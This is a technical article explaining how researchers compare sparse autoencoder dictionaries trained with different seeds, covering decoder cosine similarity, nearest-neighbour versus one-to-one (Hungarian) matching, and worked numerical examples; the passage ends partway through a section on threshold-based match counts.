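# Metrics for matching sparse autoencoder latents across training runs

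## Why latents must be paired before two dictionaries can be compared

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers use to analyze the internal activity of a larger one. It rewrites each snapshot of that activity as a sum of a few directions from a learned dictionary, which may contain thousands or even millions of them. Training starts from random weights, so repeating it with a different random seed, on the same data and with the same settings, produces a different dictionary. Its directions come in a different order, and some may have no counterpart in the first dictionary. Metrics for matching SAE latents across training runs measure how much two such dictionaries have in common, and the result depends heavily on the method of comparison.

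### What a sparse autoencoder computes

A language model processes text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it represents each token as a list of $n$ numbers called the activation vector, $x$. A single entry in this list (a "neuron") usually doesn't track one recognisable thing. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The paper attributes this to superposition, in which the network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction in the $n$-dimensional space. This can work because only a few concepts are present in any one input.

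Researchers train SAEs to find those directions. An SAE has $m$ latents, usually with $m$ much larger than $n$. Latent $i$ consists of an encoder direction $w_i$, a bias $\beta_i$ and a decoder direction $d_i$. In the version that Bricken and colleagues used, the SAE first computes how strongly each latent fires, then adds up the decoder directions in those proportions:

$$z_i = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(w_i \cdot (x - b) + \beta_i\big), \qquad \hat{x} = b + \sum_{i=1}^{m} z_i\, d_i$$

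ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, $b$ is an offset common to all latents, and $\hat{x}$ is the reconstruction of $x$. The number $z_i$ is the activation of latent $i$. A latent's code consists of its activations over many inputs, and most of these activations are zero.

Training adjusts all these parameters to minimise, on average over the data,

$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i.$$

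The squared error term penalizes inaccurate reconstruction. The other term penalizes activation, which drives most of the $z_i$ to zero, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of this penalty. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) dropped the activation penalty and kept only the $k$ largest activations on each input. They trained one of these TopK SAEs, with 16 million latents, on GPT-4 activations. Bricken and colleagues had worked with a layer of 512 neurons and dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents.

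A toy SAE with $n = 2$, $m = 3$ and $b = 0$ is small enough to check by hand. Here is what it does with the input $x = (3, 4)$:

| Latent | Encoder direction | Bias | Decoder direction | Activation on (3, 4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, −1) | −2 | (1, 0) | 0 |
| 2 | (−1, 1) | −2 | (0, 1) | 0 |
| 3 | (1, 1) | −2 | (0.6, 0.8) | 5 |

Only latent 3 fires, since $3 + 4 - 2 = 5$, and the reconstruction $5 \times (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4)$ is exact. Three times the decoder direction of latent 1 plus four times that of latent 2 also gives $(3, 4)$. With more directions than dimensions, the input alone doesn't determine its decomposition. The penalty on activation breaks the tie, because it is smaller for one activation of 5 than for activations of 3 and 4. In a real SAE, the directions must also be learned, and the outcome is much less clear-cut. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn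 Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) attribute the differences between seeds to a training objective with many local optima, any of which training may reach.

Much of the literature uses "feature" for a latent, its decoder direction and the concept it seems to detect. Paulo and Belrose distinguish a latent, which is a piece of the SAE, from a feature, which is the concept that a latent may represent. An example from Bricken and colleagues shows why this distinction matters. In their dictionary of 512 latents, a single latent fired on base64, a way of writing arbitrary data as letters and digits. Their dictionary of 4,096 had three such latents: one fired more on the letters, another more on the digits, and the third on base64 strings that encode ordinary text. The latents are easy to count, but it is much harder to say whether the model has one base64 feature or three.

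### Two changes that alter nothing

Suppose someone reorders the rows of the toy table, so that the latent with decoder direction $(0.6, 0.8)$ comes first. The reconstruction is a sum, and a sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms, so the SAE computes exactly what it did before. The same holds for any permutation $\pi$ of the latents:

$$\sum_i z_{\pi(i)}\, d_{\pi(i)} = \sum_i z_i\, d_i$$

The one condition is that each latent moves as a unit, with its encoder direction, bias and decoder direction together.

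A layer of $m$ units therefore has $m!$ equivalent orderings, as *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) describes for neural networks in general. The toy SAE has 6, and an SAE with 4,096 latents has a number of orderings about 13,000 digits long. The training objective has the same value for every ordering, so it doesn't tie a direction to a position, and the random starting weights determine which latent ends up where. Latent 17 in one run thus has no particular relation to latent 17 in another. Paulo and Belrose illustrate this with a "shuffled" SAE, a copy with its latents in random order. The copy represents the same function and contains the same features, but its weight matrices may look nothing like the original's.

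Scale is arbitrary too, at least in a ReLU SAE. Multiplying the input of a ReLU by a positive number $\alpha$ multiplies its output by $\alpha$. One can therefore multiply a latent's encoder direction and bias by $\alpha$, divide its decoder direction by $\alpha$, and leave its contribution $z_i d_i$ as it was. Doubling latent 3 in this way gives encoder direction $(2, 2)$, bias $-4$ and decoder direction $(0.3, 0.4)$. Its activation on $(3, 4)$ is now 10, and $10 \times (0.3, 0.4)$ is still $(3, 4)$. (In a TopK SAE this freedom is narrower. Doubling one latent's activation can push another latent out of the $k$ largest, and then the output does change.)

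Without a constraint, this freedom would also undermine training. The penalty on activations falls as $\alpha$ shrinks, so an SAE could reduce the penalty to almost nothing by making its activations tiny and its decoder directions very long, without becoming any sparser. The usual remedy is to fix every decoder direction at length 1, which forces $\alpha = 1$. Bricken and colleagues imposed this constraint, and Gao and colleagues rescaled the decoder directions to unit length after each training step.

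Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) describe another way to the same end. The company's researchers let the lengths vary during training but multiplied each activation in the charge by the length of its decoder direction, so that rescaling a latent gains nothing. After training they converted the SAE to an equivalent one with unit lengths:

$$w_i' = \|d_i\|\, w_i, \qquad \beta_i' = \|d_i\|\, \beta_i, \qquad d_i' = \frac{d_i}{\|d_i\|}$$

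These formulas convert the doubled latent, whose decoder direction has length 0.5, back to the original row of the table. A comparison can therefore assume unit-length decoder directions even for SAEs that did not have them in training, as long as those SAEs have been converted first.

No convention fixes the order of latents in a dictionary. Sorting them by how often they fire wouldn't reliably align two runs, because a small difference between the runs would shift every latent below that point by one place. Matching the latents therefore has to be part of the comparison.

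### Cosine similarity

To pair latents one needs a measure of how alike two of them are, and nearly all work on the subject starts from cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

The cosine of two vectors is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. It is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths, so multiplying either vector by a positive number doesn't change it. For example, $(1, 0)$ has a cosine of 0.6 with both $(0.6, 0.8)$ and $(0.3, 0.4)$. When both vectors have length 1, the cosine is their dot product.

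Without pairing, two dictionaries that differ only in the order of their latents can look dissimilar. Suppose the toy SAE is compared position by position with a shuffled copy whose decoder directions come in the order $(0.6, 0.8)$, $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$. The cosines are 0.6, 0 and 0.8, which average 0.47. If every latent is instead compared with every latent in the other dictionary, each one has a partner with a cosine of exactly 1.

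Li (2026) ran this check on full-sized SAEs trained on two vision models in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*. Li permuted the latents of each SAE, rescaled each one by a random factor between about 0.14 and 7.4, and then matched the altered copy to the original by the cosines of their decoder directions. The matching recovered every permutation. Any matching method should at least pass this test, which is an easy case because a perfect match exists.

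Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, formalize the easy case as an ideal. Two dictionaries have "strong feature consistency" if some permutation $\sigma$ and some non-zero factors $\lambda_i$ make $d_i = \lambda_i d'_{\sigma(i)}$ for every latent. SAEs trained from different seeds on real activations don't reach this ideal. Some latents have a nearly identical match in the other dictionary, some have a loosely similar one and some have nothing close, so a researcher has to decide how to summarize these differences as a number.

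### The three choices behind an overlap figure

That takes three decisions. One is the similarity measure $s(i, j)$ between latent $i$ of one SAE and latent $j$ of the other. It may be the cosine of their decoder directions, the cosine of their encoder directions, or some measure of how far their codes agree. Another is the pairing rule, which gives each latent $i$ a partner $\pi(i)$. Either each latent takes its most similar counterpart, with repeats allowed, or the rule uses every latent exactly once and maximises the total similarity, a problem that the Hungarian algorithm solves. What remains is the summary, usually an average or the share of pairs that reach some threshold $\tau$:

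$$\text{average} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} s(i, \pi(i)), \qquad \text{share} = \frac{1}{m}\,\#\{\, i : s(i, \pi(i)) \ge \tau \,\}$$

The choices are largely independent, and a single study may report several combinations. *PhysSAE* (2026), on SAEs for networks that solve physics equations, uses decoder cosine similarity and one-to-one pairing, then reports the mean, the median and the shares of pairs with similarity above 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9.

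How much the choices matter is plain from an experiment by Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*. They trained SAEs with 1,568 latents from three seeds, directly on 784-pixel images of handwritten digits, and scored the same SAEs in three ways:

| What the figure measures | Result |
|---|---|
| Average, over latents, of the highest decoder cosine found in the other SAE | 0.48 |
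| Share of latents whose highest decoder cosine exceeds 0.7 | 48% |
| Share of latents for which one-to-one pairings by encoder and by decoder pick the same partner, with both cosines above 0.7 | 1.7% |

A reader who saw only the 48% would conclude that the runs agree on about half of their latents, while one who saw only the 1.7% would conclude that they agree on almost none. The stricter rule changes both the pairing and the similarity measure, so the drop can't be attributed to either change alone. The match between 0.48 and 48% is a coincidence. The corresponding figures were 0.24 and 3.6% for SAEs that Jedryszek and Crook trained without unit-length decoder directions and without initializing each encoder direction to equal its decoder direction.

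### What is at stake

Bricken and colleagues asked whether models are in some fundamental sense composed of features, or whether features are "just a convenient post-hoc description". They took no side, but thought that finding similar features in separately trained models was evidence that the features are real. Some ambitions for AI safety depend on the answer. Paulo and Belrose cite the hope that researchers could list every feature in a model and use the list to check, for instance, that the model will never lie. But if training the autoencoder with a different seed would have produced a different list, the absence of a worrying latent from this one is weak reassurance.

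Unmatched latents also cause practical problems. Song and colleagues point out that people spend a lot of effort working out what individual latents respond to, and must start again with each new SAE unless they can match its latents to the old ones. Li makes a similar point about editing. A researcher who removes one latent's contribution from a vision model and expects the edit to carry over to another SAE assumes that the feature belongs to the model and not to one SAE training run.

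Researchers interpret the evidence so far differently. Paulo and Belrose found that only 30% of latents in their largest comparison, on the language model Llama 3 8B, had a counterpart under their rule. They concluded that an SAE gives a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of activation space, not a universal list. Song and colleagues reported a consistency of 0.80 for TopK SAEs on language-model activations and argued that stable dictionaries are achievable. These figures conflict less than they seem to, because the first is the share of latents that pass a strict test, the second is an average similarity, and they come from different SAEs.

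A low score can also have more than one explanation. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found that latents which rarely reappear across seeds still tend to span the same region of activation space. Similarly, two people can each draw a pair of axes at different angles on a flat sheet of paper, and both pairs will span the sheet even though no axis in one matches an axis in the other.

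Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) explain in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* that if every run recovered a model's true features, the runs would have to agree with each other. Poor agreement therefore rules out reliable recovery of any such features. Two runs with the same design and data can make the same mistake, so good agreement doesn't establish recovery.

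## Cosine similarity between decoder directions

The cosine between two latents' decoder directions, or decoder cosine for short, is the default measure of similarity largely because it is cheap. It needs only the trained weights. Nobody has to run text through the language model or store a single activation. If the unit-length decoder directions of one SAE are the columns of a matrix $D$ and those of the other are the columns of $D'$, one multiplication gives the cosine of every latent with every latent in the other dictionary:

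$$C = D^{\top} D', \qquad C_{ij} = d_i \cdot d'_j$$

This makes very large comparisons practical. Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 SAEs with 16,384 latents each on GPT-2, a small language model, and compared one of them with the other 95, which required about 268 million cosines per comparison. *Mechanistic Permutability* (2025) also uses only weights, without input data, to follow latents from one layer of a model to the next.

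A better reason to compare decoder directions is that the decoder direction is what a latent adds to the reconstruction, so two latents with the same direction move it in the same direction. When Bricken and colleagues mapped the directions from three dictionaries of different sizes together, latents for related things, such as base64 or Arabic script, formed tight clusters. They attribute the clusters to related latents having similar effects on what the model predicts next, and so corresponding to similar patterns of neuron activity.

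### From cosines to angles

Cosines near the top of the scale are easy to misread. Take two unit vectors $u$ and $v$ with cosine $c$, and split $v$ into a part along $u$ and a part at right angles to it:

$$v = c\,u + \sqrt{1 - c^2}\; w, \qquad w \perp u, \quad \|w\| = 1$$

If two unit decoder directions $u$ and $v$ have cosine similarity $c$, then $c^2$ of $v$'s squared length lies along $u$ and the remaining $1 - c^2$ is orthogonal to it. For example, $(0.6, 0.8)$ and $(0.8, 0.6)$ have a cosine similarity of 0.96. Subtracting $0.96 \times (0.6, 0.8)$ from $(0.8, 0.6)$ leaves $(0.224, -0.168)$, whose squared length is $1 - 0.96^2 \approx 0.078$.

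| Cosine | Angle | Squared length of one vector that the other leaves unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 70° | 88% |
| 0.5 | 60° | 75% |
| 0.7 | 46° | 51% |
| 0.9 | 26° | 19% |
| 0.96 | 16° | 8% |
| 0.99 | 8° | 2% |

Two decoder directions with a cosine similarity of 0.7, the usual threshold for a match, are about 46° apart, and slightly more than half of each vector's squared length is unexplained by the other. They are still far closer than two unrelated directions would be in a space with hundreds of dimensions, where such directions are almost always nearly perpendicular. But matches at this threshold don't carry over from one pair to the next, since two latents can each have a cosine of 0.7 with a third and be 91° apart.

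Paulo and Belrose give examples of latent pairs from two seeds at different similarities, with explanations written by a language model. At a similarity of 0.97, both latents fired on adverbs of frequency such as "often", and at 0.75 both fired on percent signs. At 0.44, one latent's explanation was abbreviated place or institution names in legal citations, and the other's was punctuation marks. The similarity seems to be the average of the encoder and decoder cosines, which is how EleutherAI, their research group, defines "alignment" in its blog post on the work. Below 0.7, Paulo and Belrose deliberately picked pairs with one good explanation and one poor one, so the contrast is sharper than a random sample would show.

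### Whether the sign counts

Song and colleagues' metric takes the absolute value of the cosine, so it would count two latents with opposite decoder directions, whose cosine is −1, as a perfect match. The metric comes from independent component analysis, a technique for separating mixed signals. The sign of a recovered component is arbitrary there, because −3 times $-d$ is the same signal as 3 times $d$. The sign is also arbitrary in the synthetic data on which they tested the metric, because they drew the non-zero codes from a normal distribution and about half were negative.

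An SAE whose activations can't be negative can't make up for a reversed decoder direction by reversing the sign of the activation. If a latent with decoder direction $(0.6, 0.8)$ fires at 5, it adds $(3, 4)$ to the reconstruction. A latent with direction $(-0.6, -0.8)$ that fires at 5 adds $(-3, -4)$, which cancels the first contribution. Neither latent can reproduce the other's contribution with an allowed activation, so the signed cosine is the better choice for ordinary SAEs. The absolute value is appropriate for the looser question of whether two dictionaries contain the same lines through the origin, regardless of which way each latent points along them.

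Papers differ on whether to use the signed or absolute cosine. Paulo and Belrose, Gerasimov and colleagues, and *PhysSAE* use the signed cosine. Jedryszek and Crook say their procedure follows Paulo and Belrose, but they take the absolute value, as Song and colleagues do. *Beyond SAEs* (2026), which compares dictionaries trained on an image model, pairs latents by absolute cosine, but its formula for the final average uses the signed cosine. A pair with a cosine of −0.9 could therefore be matched and then lower the average.

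Taking the absolute value also slightly raises the similarity expected by chance. It has the same effect as adding the opposite of every direction to the other dictionary, which doubles the number of candidates that might happen to resemble a given latent. For two random directions in 512 dimensions, the average signed cosine is 0, while Jedryszek and Crook note that the average absolute cosine is about 0.035.

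### What the cosine leaves out

The decoder cosine ignores a latent's encoder direction and bias, which determine when it fires and how strongly. The three latents below all have the decoder direction $(0.6, 0.8)$, so every pair has a cosine of exactly 1:

| Latent | Encoder direction | Bias | Activation on (3, 4) | Activation on (4, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 1) | −2 | 5 | 3 |
| B | (1, 1) | −6 | 1 | 0 |
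| C | (1, −1) | −2 | 0 | 1 |

Latents A and B differ only in their bias, but A fires on both inputs and B fires on only one. B and C never fire on the same input.

Training discourages extreme mismatches between a latent's decoder direction and the inputs it fires on, because they make the reconstruction worse. Milder cases, in which latents with similar decoder directions fire on different inputs, do seem to occur. Bricken and colleagues found separate base64 latents for letters and for digits that promoted largely the same next tokens, though the digit latent gave less weight to further digits. If similar effects go with similar decoder directions, as they argue, these two latents should have high decoder cosine similarity despite firing on different characters.

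Decoder cosine similarity also does not depend on how often a latent fires. A latent that fires on every tenth token counts as much toward an average of decoder cosines as one that fires once in a million tokens. Dead latents, which never or almost never fire, also count equally unless the researcher removes them first. Comparing encoder directions reveals some of these differences, and comparing codes reveals more.

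### The two dictionaries must share a space

A dot product multiplies corresponding entries of two vectors and adds the products, so it is only meaningful if each entry refers to the same coordinate for both SAEs. Two SAEs trained on the same layer of the same model meet this condition unless their inputs were transformed differently.

Separately trained models generally don't meet it. Imagine a model B that is a perfect copy of model A, except that all its activation vectors at some layer are rotated, and its later layers compensate. If $x$ is an activation vector in A, the one in B is $Rx$, where $R$ is a rotation matrix. Now take an SAE for A and rotate its encoder directions, decoder directions and offset in the same way. Because rotation preserves dot products,

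$$(R w_i) \cdot (R x) = w_i \cdot x,$$

every latent fires exactly as before, and the reconstruction is $R\hat{x}$, which is just what B needs. The two SAEs do the same thing, latent for latent. Yet the cosine between $d_i$ and $R d_i$ depends entirely on $R$. A quarter turn takes $(0.6, 0.8)$ to $(-0.8, 0.6)$, and the cosine is 0.

For this reason, *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (Lan, Torr and colleagues, 2024) pairs latents across models by how well their activations correlate on the same text, instead of using decoder cosines. It then compares the two sets of decoder directions with measures that a rotation can't change. In some of its comparisons, the cosine would be undefined because the models' activation vectors differ in size. Pythia-70m, a small open language model, has activation vectors with 512 entries, while the larger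 Pythia-160m has vectors with 768.

Decoder cosines should be low when two SAEs have no shared space. As baselines, the student blog post *Sparse Autoencoder Universality* used SAEs from two different layers and SAEs with random weights. The maximum cosines were around 0.15 and never reached 0.20.

### A puzzling result from separately trained models

*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) appears to break this rule. McCann took activations from the residual stream, the running vector that each layer of a transformer reads and adds to. The models were nine copies of Pythia-70m that EleutherAI had trained from different seeds, and several copies of a toy model with 64-dimensional activations that tracks nested brackets. McCann trained a separate ReLU SAE on each copy, with 8 or 32 times as many latents as dimensions, and compared the decoders directly.

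The decoders looked very similar. At Pythia's intermediate layers, at least 99% of latents had a counterpart with a cosine similarity above 0.5, and each latent's highest cosine similarity averaged 0.91 to 0.93. That average was 0.89 in the toy model.

McCann then applied one copy's SAE to another copy's activations, and it failed badly. The measure was explained variance, which is 1 for perfect reconstruction, 0 for always guessing the mean and negative for anything worse than that. On Pythia, the average across copies ranged from 0.75 at the best layer to −2.11 at the worst, and on the toy model it went as low as −6.56. The remedy was to find the single rotation that best lined up the two sets of activations:

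$$R = \arg\min_{O} \|A_N O - A_0\|_F, \qquad O \text{ orthogonal}$$

Here $A_0$ and $A_N$ hold the two copies' activations on the same inputs, one vector per row, with the mean subtracted. After McCann rotated the activations, the original SAE reconstructed them with an explained variance of 0.85 to 0.99 on Pythia and 0.976 to 0.990 on the toy model. The rotations looked random, since their distance from the identity matrix, $\|R - I\|_F$, averaged 31.99, and a random rotation in 512 dimensions gives $\sqrt{2 \times 512} = 32$.

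McCann concludes that the decoders align while the encoders read from a rotated frame. It is hard to see how both findings could reflect what the SAEs learned. If one copy's activations are a random rotation of another's, the decoder directions learned from them should be randomly rotated too. McCann accepts this in the discussion, which treats the feature directions of two seeds as matching only after a rotation, but the cosines of 0.9 were measured without that rotation.

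Chance can't account for these similarities. The closest of 4,096 random directions in 512 dimensions has a cosine of about 0.16 with any given direction, and the closest of 16,384 has a cosine of about 0.17. In the toy model's 64 dimensions the figure is roughly 0.4, which makes its threshold of 0.5 fairly lenient, but an average of 0.89 is still far above what chance would produce.

Nor can a few directions that the rotation happened to leave alone. The distance obeys

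$$\|R - I\|_F^2 = 2n - 2\,\mathrm{tr}(R),$$

and each direction that $R$ leaves fixed adds 1 to the trace $\mathrm{tr}(R)$. With $n = 512$, even the low end of the range that McCann gives for most pairs, 31.94, corresponds to a trace of about 2. A couple of fixed directions can't supply close matches for thousands of latents, unless nearly all of those latents point along them.

A likelier explanation is that the SAEs started from the same random weights and didn't move far. If two decoder directions start out identical and drift in unrelated directions until each has a cosine of $c$ with its starting point, their cosine with each other is about $c^2$. A cosine of 0.92 between them requires a $c$ of about 0.96, a drift of only 16°. McCann does not report the SAEs' starting weights, so this is a conjecture, but two details fit it. First, McCann trained on about 65,000 tokens (256 sequences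 of 256), whereas Paulo and Belrose used 8 billion. Second, an SAE can score fairly well on interpretability without moving its decoder much. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested three baselines with partly random weights or activation patterns, one of which kept every decoder direction at a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting value. The baselines scored 0.87 on interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained SAEs. Comparing each of McCann's trained decoders with its own starting weights would show whether the conjecture is right.

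The 0.9 looks even stranger next to results from SAEs trained on a single copy of Pythia-70m, where the shared space is guaranteed. Jedryszek and Crook trained TopK SAEs from three seeds on one such model, and without a weight penalty the average highest cosine was at most 0.32. Liu's *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning* reports that SAEs reach low reconstruction error while their decoders still agree across seeds no better than random dictionaries do. Liu checked this on three sizes of Pythia. The comparison is imperfect because ReLU SAEs tend to agree more than TopK ones. Paulo and Belrose cite earlier work in which over 90% of latents were shared between seeds on GPT-2, with ReLU SAEs and smaller dictionaries.

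The failed transfer and its repair don't depend on the decoder cosines. They are good evidence that separately trained models use different coordinates, but weaker evidence that the models share individual features. When McCann fed the toy SAE random Gaussian noise with the same mean and covariance as the real activations, it reconstructed the noise with an explained variance of 0.94 to 0.98. A rotation that lines up the overall shape of two sets of activations could therefore restore most of the reconstruction by itself. When McCann ran the same Pythia SAE on both copies' activations, the correlation between a latent's firing on one and its firing on the other averaged at most 0.08 before the rotation and 0.25 to 0.44 after it, which is a large improvement but still far from identical behaviour.

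McCann varied the seed of the language model as well as the seed of the SAE trained on it. When two SAEs share a model, there is no rotation to undo, so this doesn't count against decoder cosine as a measure across SAE seeds. For comparisons between models, McCann's forum post *Features of SAEs are universal* recommends reporting the decoder cosine and the explained variance before and after rotation. It would make sense to also report the decoder cosine recomputed after rotation, since only then are the two sets of directions in the same space.

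## Nearest neighbour or one-to-one assignment

Comparing two SAEs by the cosines between all pairs of their latents requires a rule for which cosines to count. The two usual rules are nearest-neighbour pairing, which lets several latents share their most similar counterpart, and one-to-one assignment, in which no two latents share a counterpart.

Two SAEs with three latents each, A and B, are enough to show how the rules differ. Suppose their decoder cosines are:

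| | B1 | B2 | B3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| A2 | 0.92 | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| A3 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.25 |

The directions A2, B1, A1 and B2 lie almost in a plane, in that order, each 18° to 26° from the next. So A1 is close to both B1 and B2, and B1 is close to both A1 and A2. A3 and B3 are not close to any direction in the other dictionary.

### Mean maximum cosine similarity

Averaging the cosines under nearest-neighbour pairing gives the mean maximum cosine similarity, or MMCS:

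$$\mathrm{MMCS}(A \to B) = \frac{1}{m_A}\sum_{i=1}^{m_A} \max_{j}\; \cos(d_i, d'_j)$$

Here $m_A$ is the number of latents in A. The highest cosines in the three rows are 0.95, 0.92 and 0.30, so the MMCS from A to B is 0.72.

Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge introduced the measure for a different purpose in *[Interim research report] Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, a 2022 report from the AI safety company Conjecture. They wanted to know whether an SAE could recover directions they had chosen themselves. They drew twice as many random directions as the space had dimensions, made artificial activation vectors by adding up a few at a time, and trained a ReLU SAE on them. For each true direction, they took the highest cosine with any learned direction. Dictionaries between one and eight times the size of the true set recovered it almost completely.

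The score measures how well the SAE recovered the true features and does not penalise any other latents it learned. An SAE with eight times as many latents as there are true features could have seven spurious latents for every correct one and still score 1.

Double counting was a minor concern in that setting. The true directions were random and so nearly perpendicular, and a single learned direction can't have a cosine above 0.71 with both of two perpendicular directions. A score near 1 therefore meant that nearly every true direction had its own learned direction. Double counting is a greater risk when comparing two dictionaries learned from real activations, because either may contain several latents that point in similar directions.

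Middling scores are harder to interpret. *[Research Update] Sparse Autoencoder features are bimodal*, a forum post on language-model SAEs, found that latents' highest cosines against a larger dictionary cluster near 0.3 and near 1. An MMCS of 0.65 could thus describe a dictionary in which half the latents have an excellent counterpart and half have none, but it could also describe one in which no latent has a good counterpart. Another post, *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders more quickly*, initialised the decoder directions to samples of artificial data and got an MMCS of about 0.65 before any training. Each sample was a sum of a few true directions, so it partly resembled each of them.

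The true directions in a real language model are unknown, so Conjecture proposed comparing learned dictionaries with each other. Its researchers reasoned that two dictionaries that agree are probably right, because a dictionary can be wrong in many ways but right in only one. Braun, Taylor, Sharkey and colleagues later applied the same calculation to different seeds in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024). Their SAEs had 46,080 latents each and were trained on GPT-2's activations. Ordinary SAEs learned similar directions from different seeds. SAEs trained only to preserve the model's final output did not, but adding a penalty for errors in later layers' activations made their directions similar too.

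### Double counting and asymmetry

In the three-latent example, B1 is the nearest neighbour of both A1 and A2, so the average of 0.72 uses B1 twice and never uses B3. If we start from B instead, the highest cosines in the three columns are 0.95, 0.90 and 0.25, and their average is 0.70. This average uses A1 twice and never uses A2.

The gap is small here, but it can be very large. Suppose A has four latents, each with a cosine of 0.9 to the same latent of B, and B's three other latents have a cosine of 0.1 with everything in A. The MMCS is 0.9 from A to B and 0.3 from B to A, because every latent in A has a close match in B but only one of B's four latents has a close match in A.

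Jedryszek and Crook average the scores from the two directions. The average doesn't depend on which SAE comes first, but for the clustered example it is 0.6, which doesn't reflect the score in either direction. Reporting both scores would be more informative, because a large gap between them means that one dictionary has several latents where the other has one.

### One-to-one assignment

One-to-one assignment rules out shared partners. For two SAEs with $m$ latents each, it looks for the permutation $\pi$ with the largest total similarity:

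$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi} \sum_{i=1}^{m} s(i, \pi(i))$$

Paulo and Belrose write the same problem in matrix form, as finding the permutation matrix $P$ that maximises $\mathrm{tr}(P^\top D^\top D')$. Reordering the table of cosines by $P$ puts the chosen pairs on the diagonal, and the trace sums their cosines.

A greedy shortcut is to pair the two most similar latents, remove both and repeat. It first pairs A1 with B1 at 0.95, which leaves A2 with B2 at 0.40 and A3 with B3 at 0.25. The best assignment instead pairs A1 with B2 so that A2 can be paired with B1.

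| Rule | Pairs | Cosines | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour from A | A1–B1, A2–B1, A3–B2 | 0.95, 0.92, 0.30 | 0.72 |
| Nearest neighbour from B | B1–A1, B2–A1, B3–A3 | 0.95, 0.90, 0.25 | 0.70 |
| One-to-one assignment | A1–B2, A2–B1, A3–B3 | 0.90, 0.92, 0.25 | 0.69 |
| Greedy | A1–B1, A2–B2, A3–B3 | 0.95, 0.40, 0.25 | 0.53 |

(Taking absolute values of the similarities before assigning and averaging gives the mean correlation coefficient.)

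### How the Hungarian algorithm finds the best assignment

Three latents have only six permutations, so one can simply try them all, but that is hopeless for thousands. The Hungarian algorithm gets there by lowering an upper bound. It gives every latent of A a number $u_i$ and every latent of B a number $v_j$, such that

$$u_i + v_j \ge s(i, j) \quad \text{for every pair.}$$

An assignment uses each latent once, so its total similarity can't exceed the sum of all the $u_i$ and $v_j$. Call a pair tight if $u_i + v_j$ equals its similarity exactly. If some assignment consists only of tight pairs, its total equals the bound, and no other assignment can beat it. The algorithm keeps lowering the bound until such an assignment exists:

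| Stage | $u$ for A1, A2, A3 | $v$ for B1, B2, B3 | Bound | Tight pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.95, 0.92, 0.30 | 0, 0, 0 | 2.17 | A1–B1, A2–B1, A3–B2 |
| After one adjustment | 0.90, 0.87, 0.30 | 0.05, 0, 0 | 2.12 | the same and A1–B2 |
| After two | 0.85, 0.82, 0.25 | 0.10, 0.05, 0 | 2.07 | the same and A3–B3 |

At the start, each $u_i$ is the highest cosine in its row and each $v_j$ is zero. The tight pairs are then the nearest-neighbour pairs, which aren't a one-to-one assignment because A1 and A2 are both paired with B1. The algorithm lowers $u_1$ and $u_2$ and raises $v_1$ by the same amount, which keeps their existing pairs tight, until a new pair becomes tight. This happens when the amount reaches 0.05, the difference between A1's cosines with B1 and B2. The bound also falls by 0.05, because $u_1$ and $u_2$ each fall by that amount and only $v_1$ rises by it.

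All three latents of A now have tight pairs only with B1 and B2. Lowering the numbers for A's three latents by another 0.05 and raising those for B1 and B2 by the same amount makes A3–B3 tight. The tight pairs A1–B2, A2–B1 and A3–B3 use every latent once, and their total of 2.07 equals the bound.

The starting bound is the nearest-neighbour total, so the one-to-one average can never exceed the MMCS computed in either direction. If no two latents share a nearest neighbour, the algorithm stops at the first stage and the two rules give identical results. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses a similar idea in a proof. If a clear margin separates the underlying features and each run's latents lie close enough to them, the remaining errors are too small to change the best assignment.

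One-to-one assignment also creates meaningless pairs. A3 and B3 have a cosine of 0.25 and are paired only because no other latents are left. In large dictionaries, the method pairs all the latents without a counterpart in this way, which lowers the average. *PhysSAE* treats an average of about 0.35 under one-to-one assignment as low consistency, but the same average could come from a minority of excellent pairs among poor ones or from uniformly poor pairs.

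### The largest total is not always the most matches

Many studies count the pairs above a threshold instead of averaging, but the Hungarian algorithm doesn't maximise that count. Consider two SAEs with two latents each:

| | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| A2 | 0.70 | 0.45 |

Pairing A1 with B1 and A2 with B2 gives a total of 1.44, and the alternative gives 1.40. The algorithm therefore picks the first, even though only one of its pairs reaches 0.7 and both pairs in the alternative do.

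Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, count matches directly. They draw a link between two latents whenever their similarity is at least $t$, and find the largest set of links in which no latent appears twice:

$$\mu_t = \max\,\{\,|M| : M \text{ is one-to-one and } s(i,j) \ge t \text{ for every } (i,j) \in M\,\}$$

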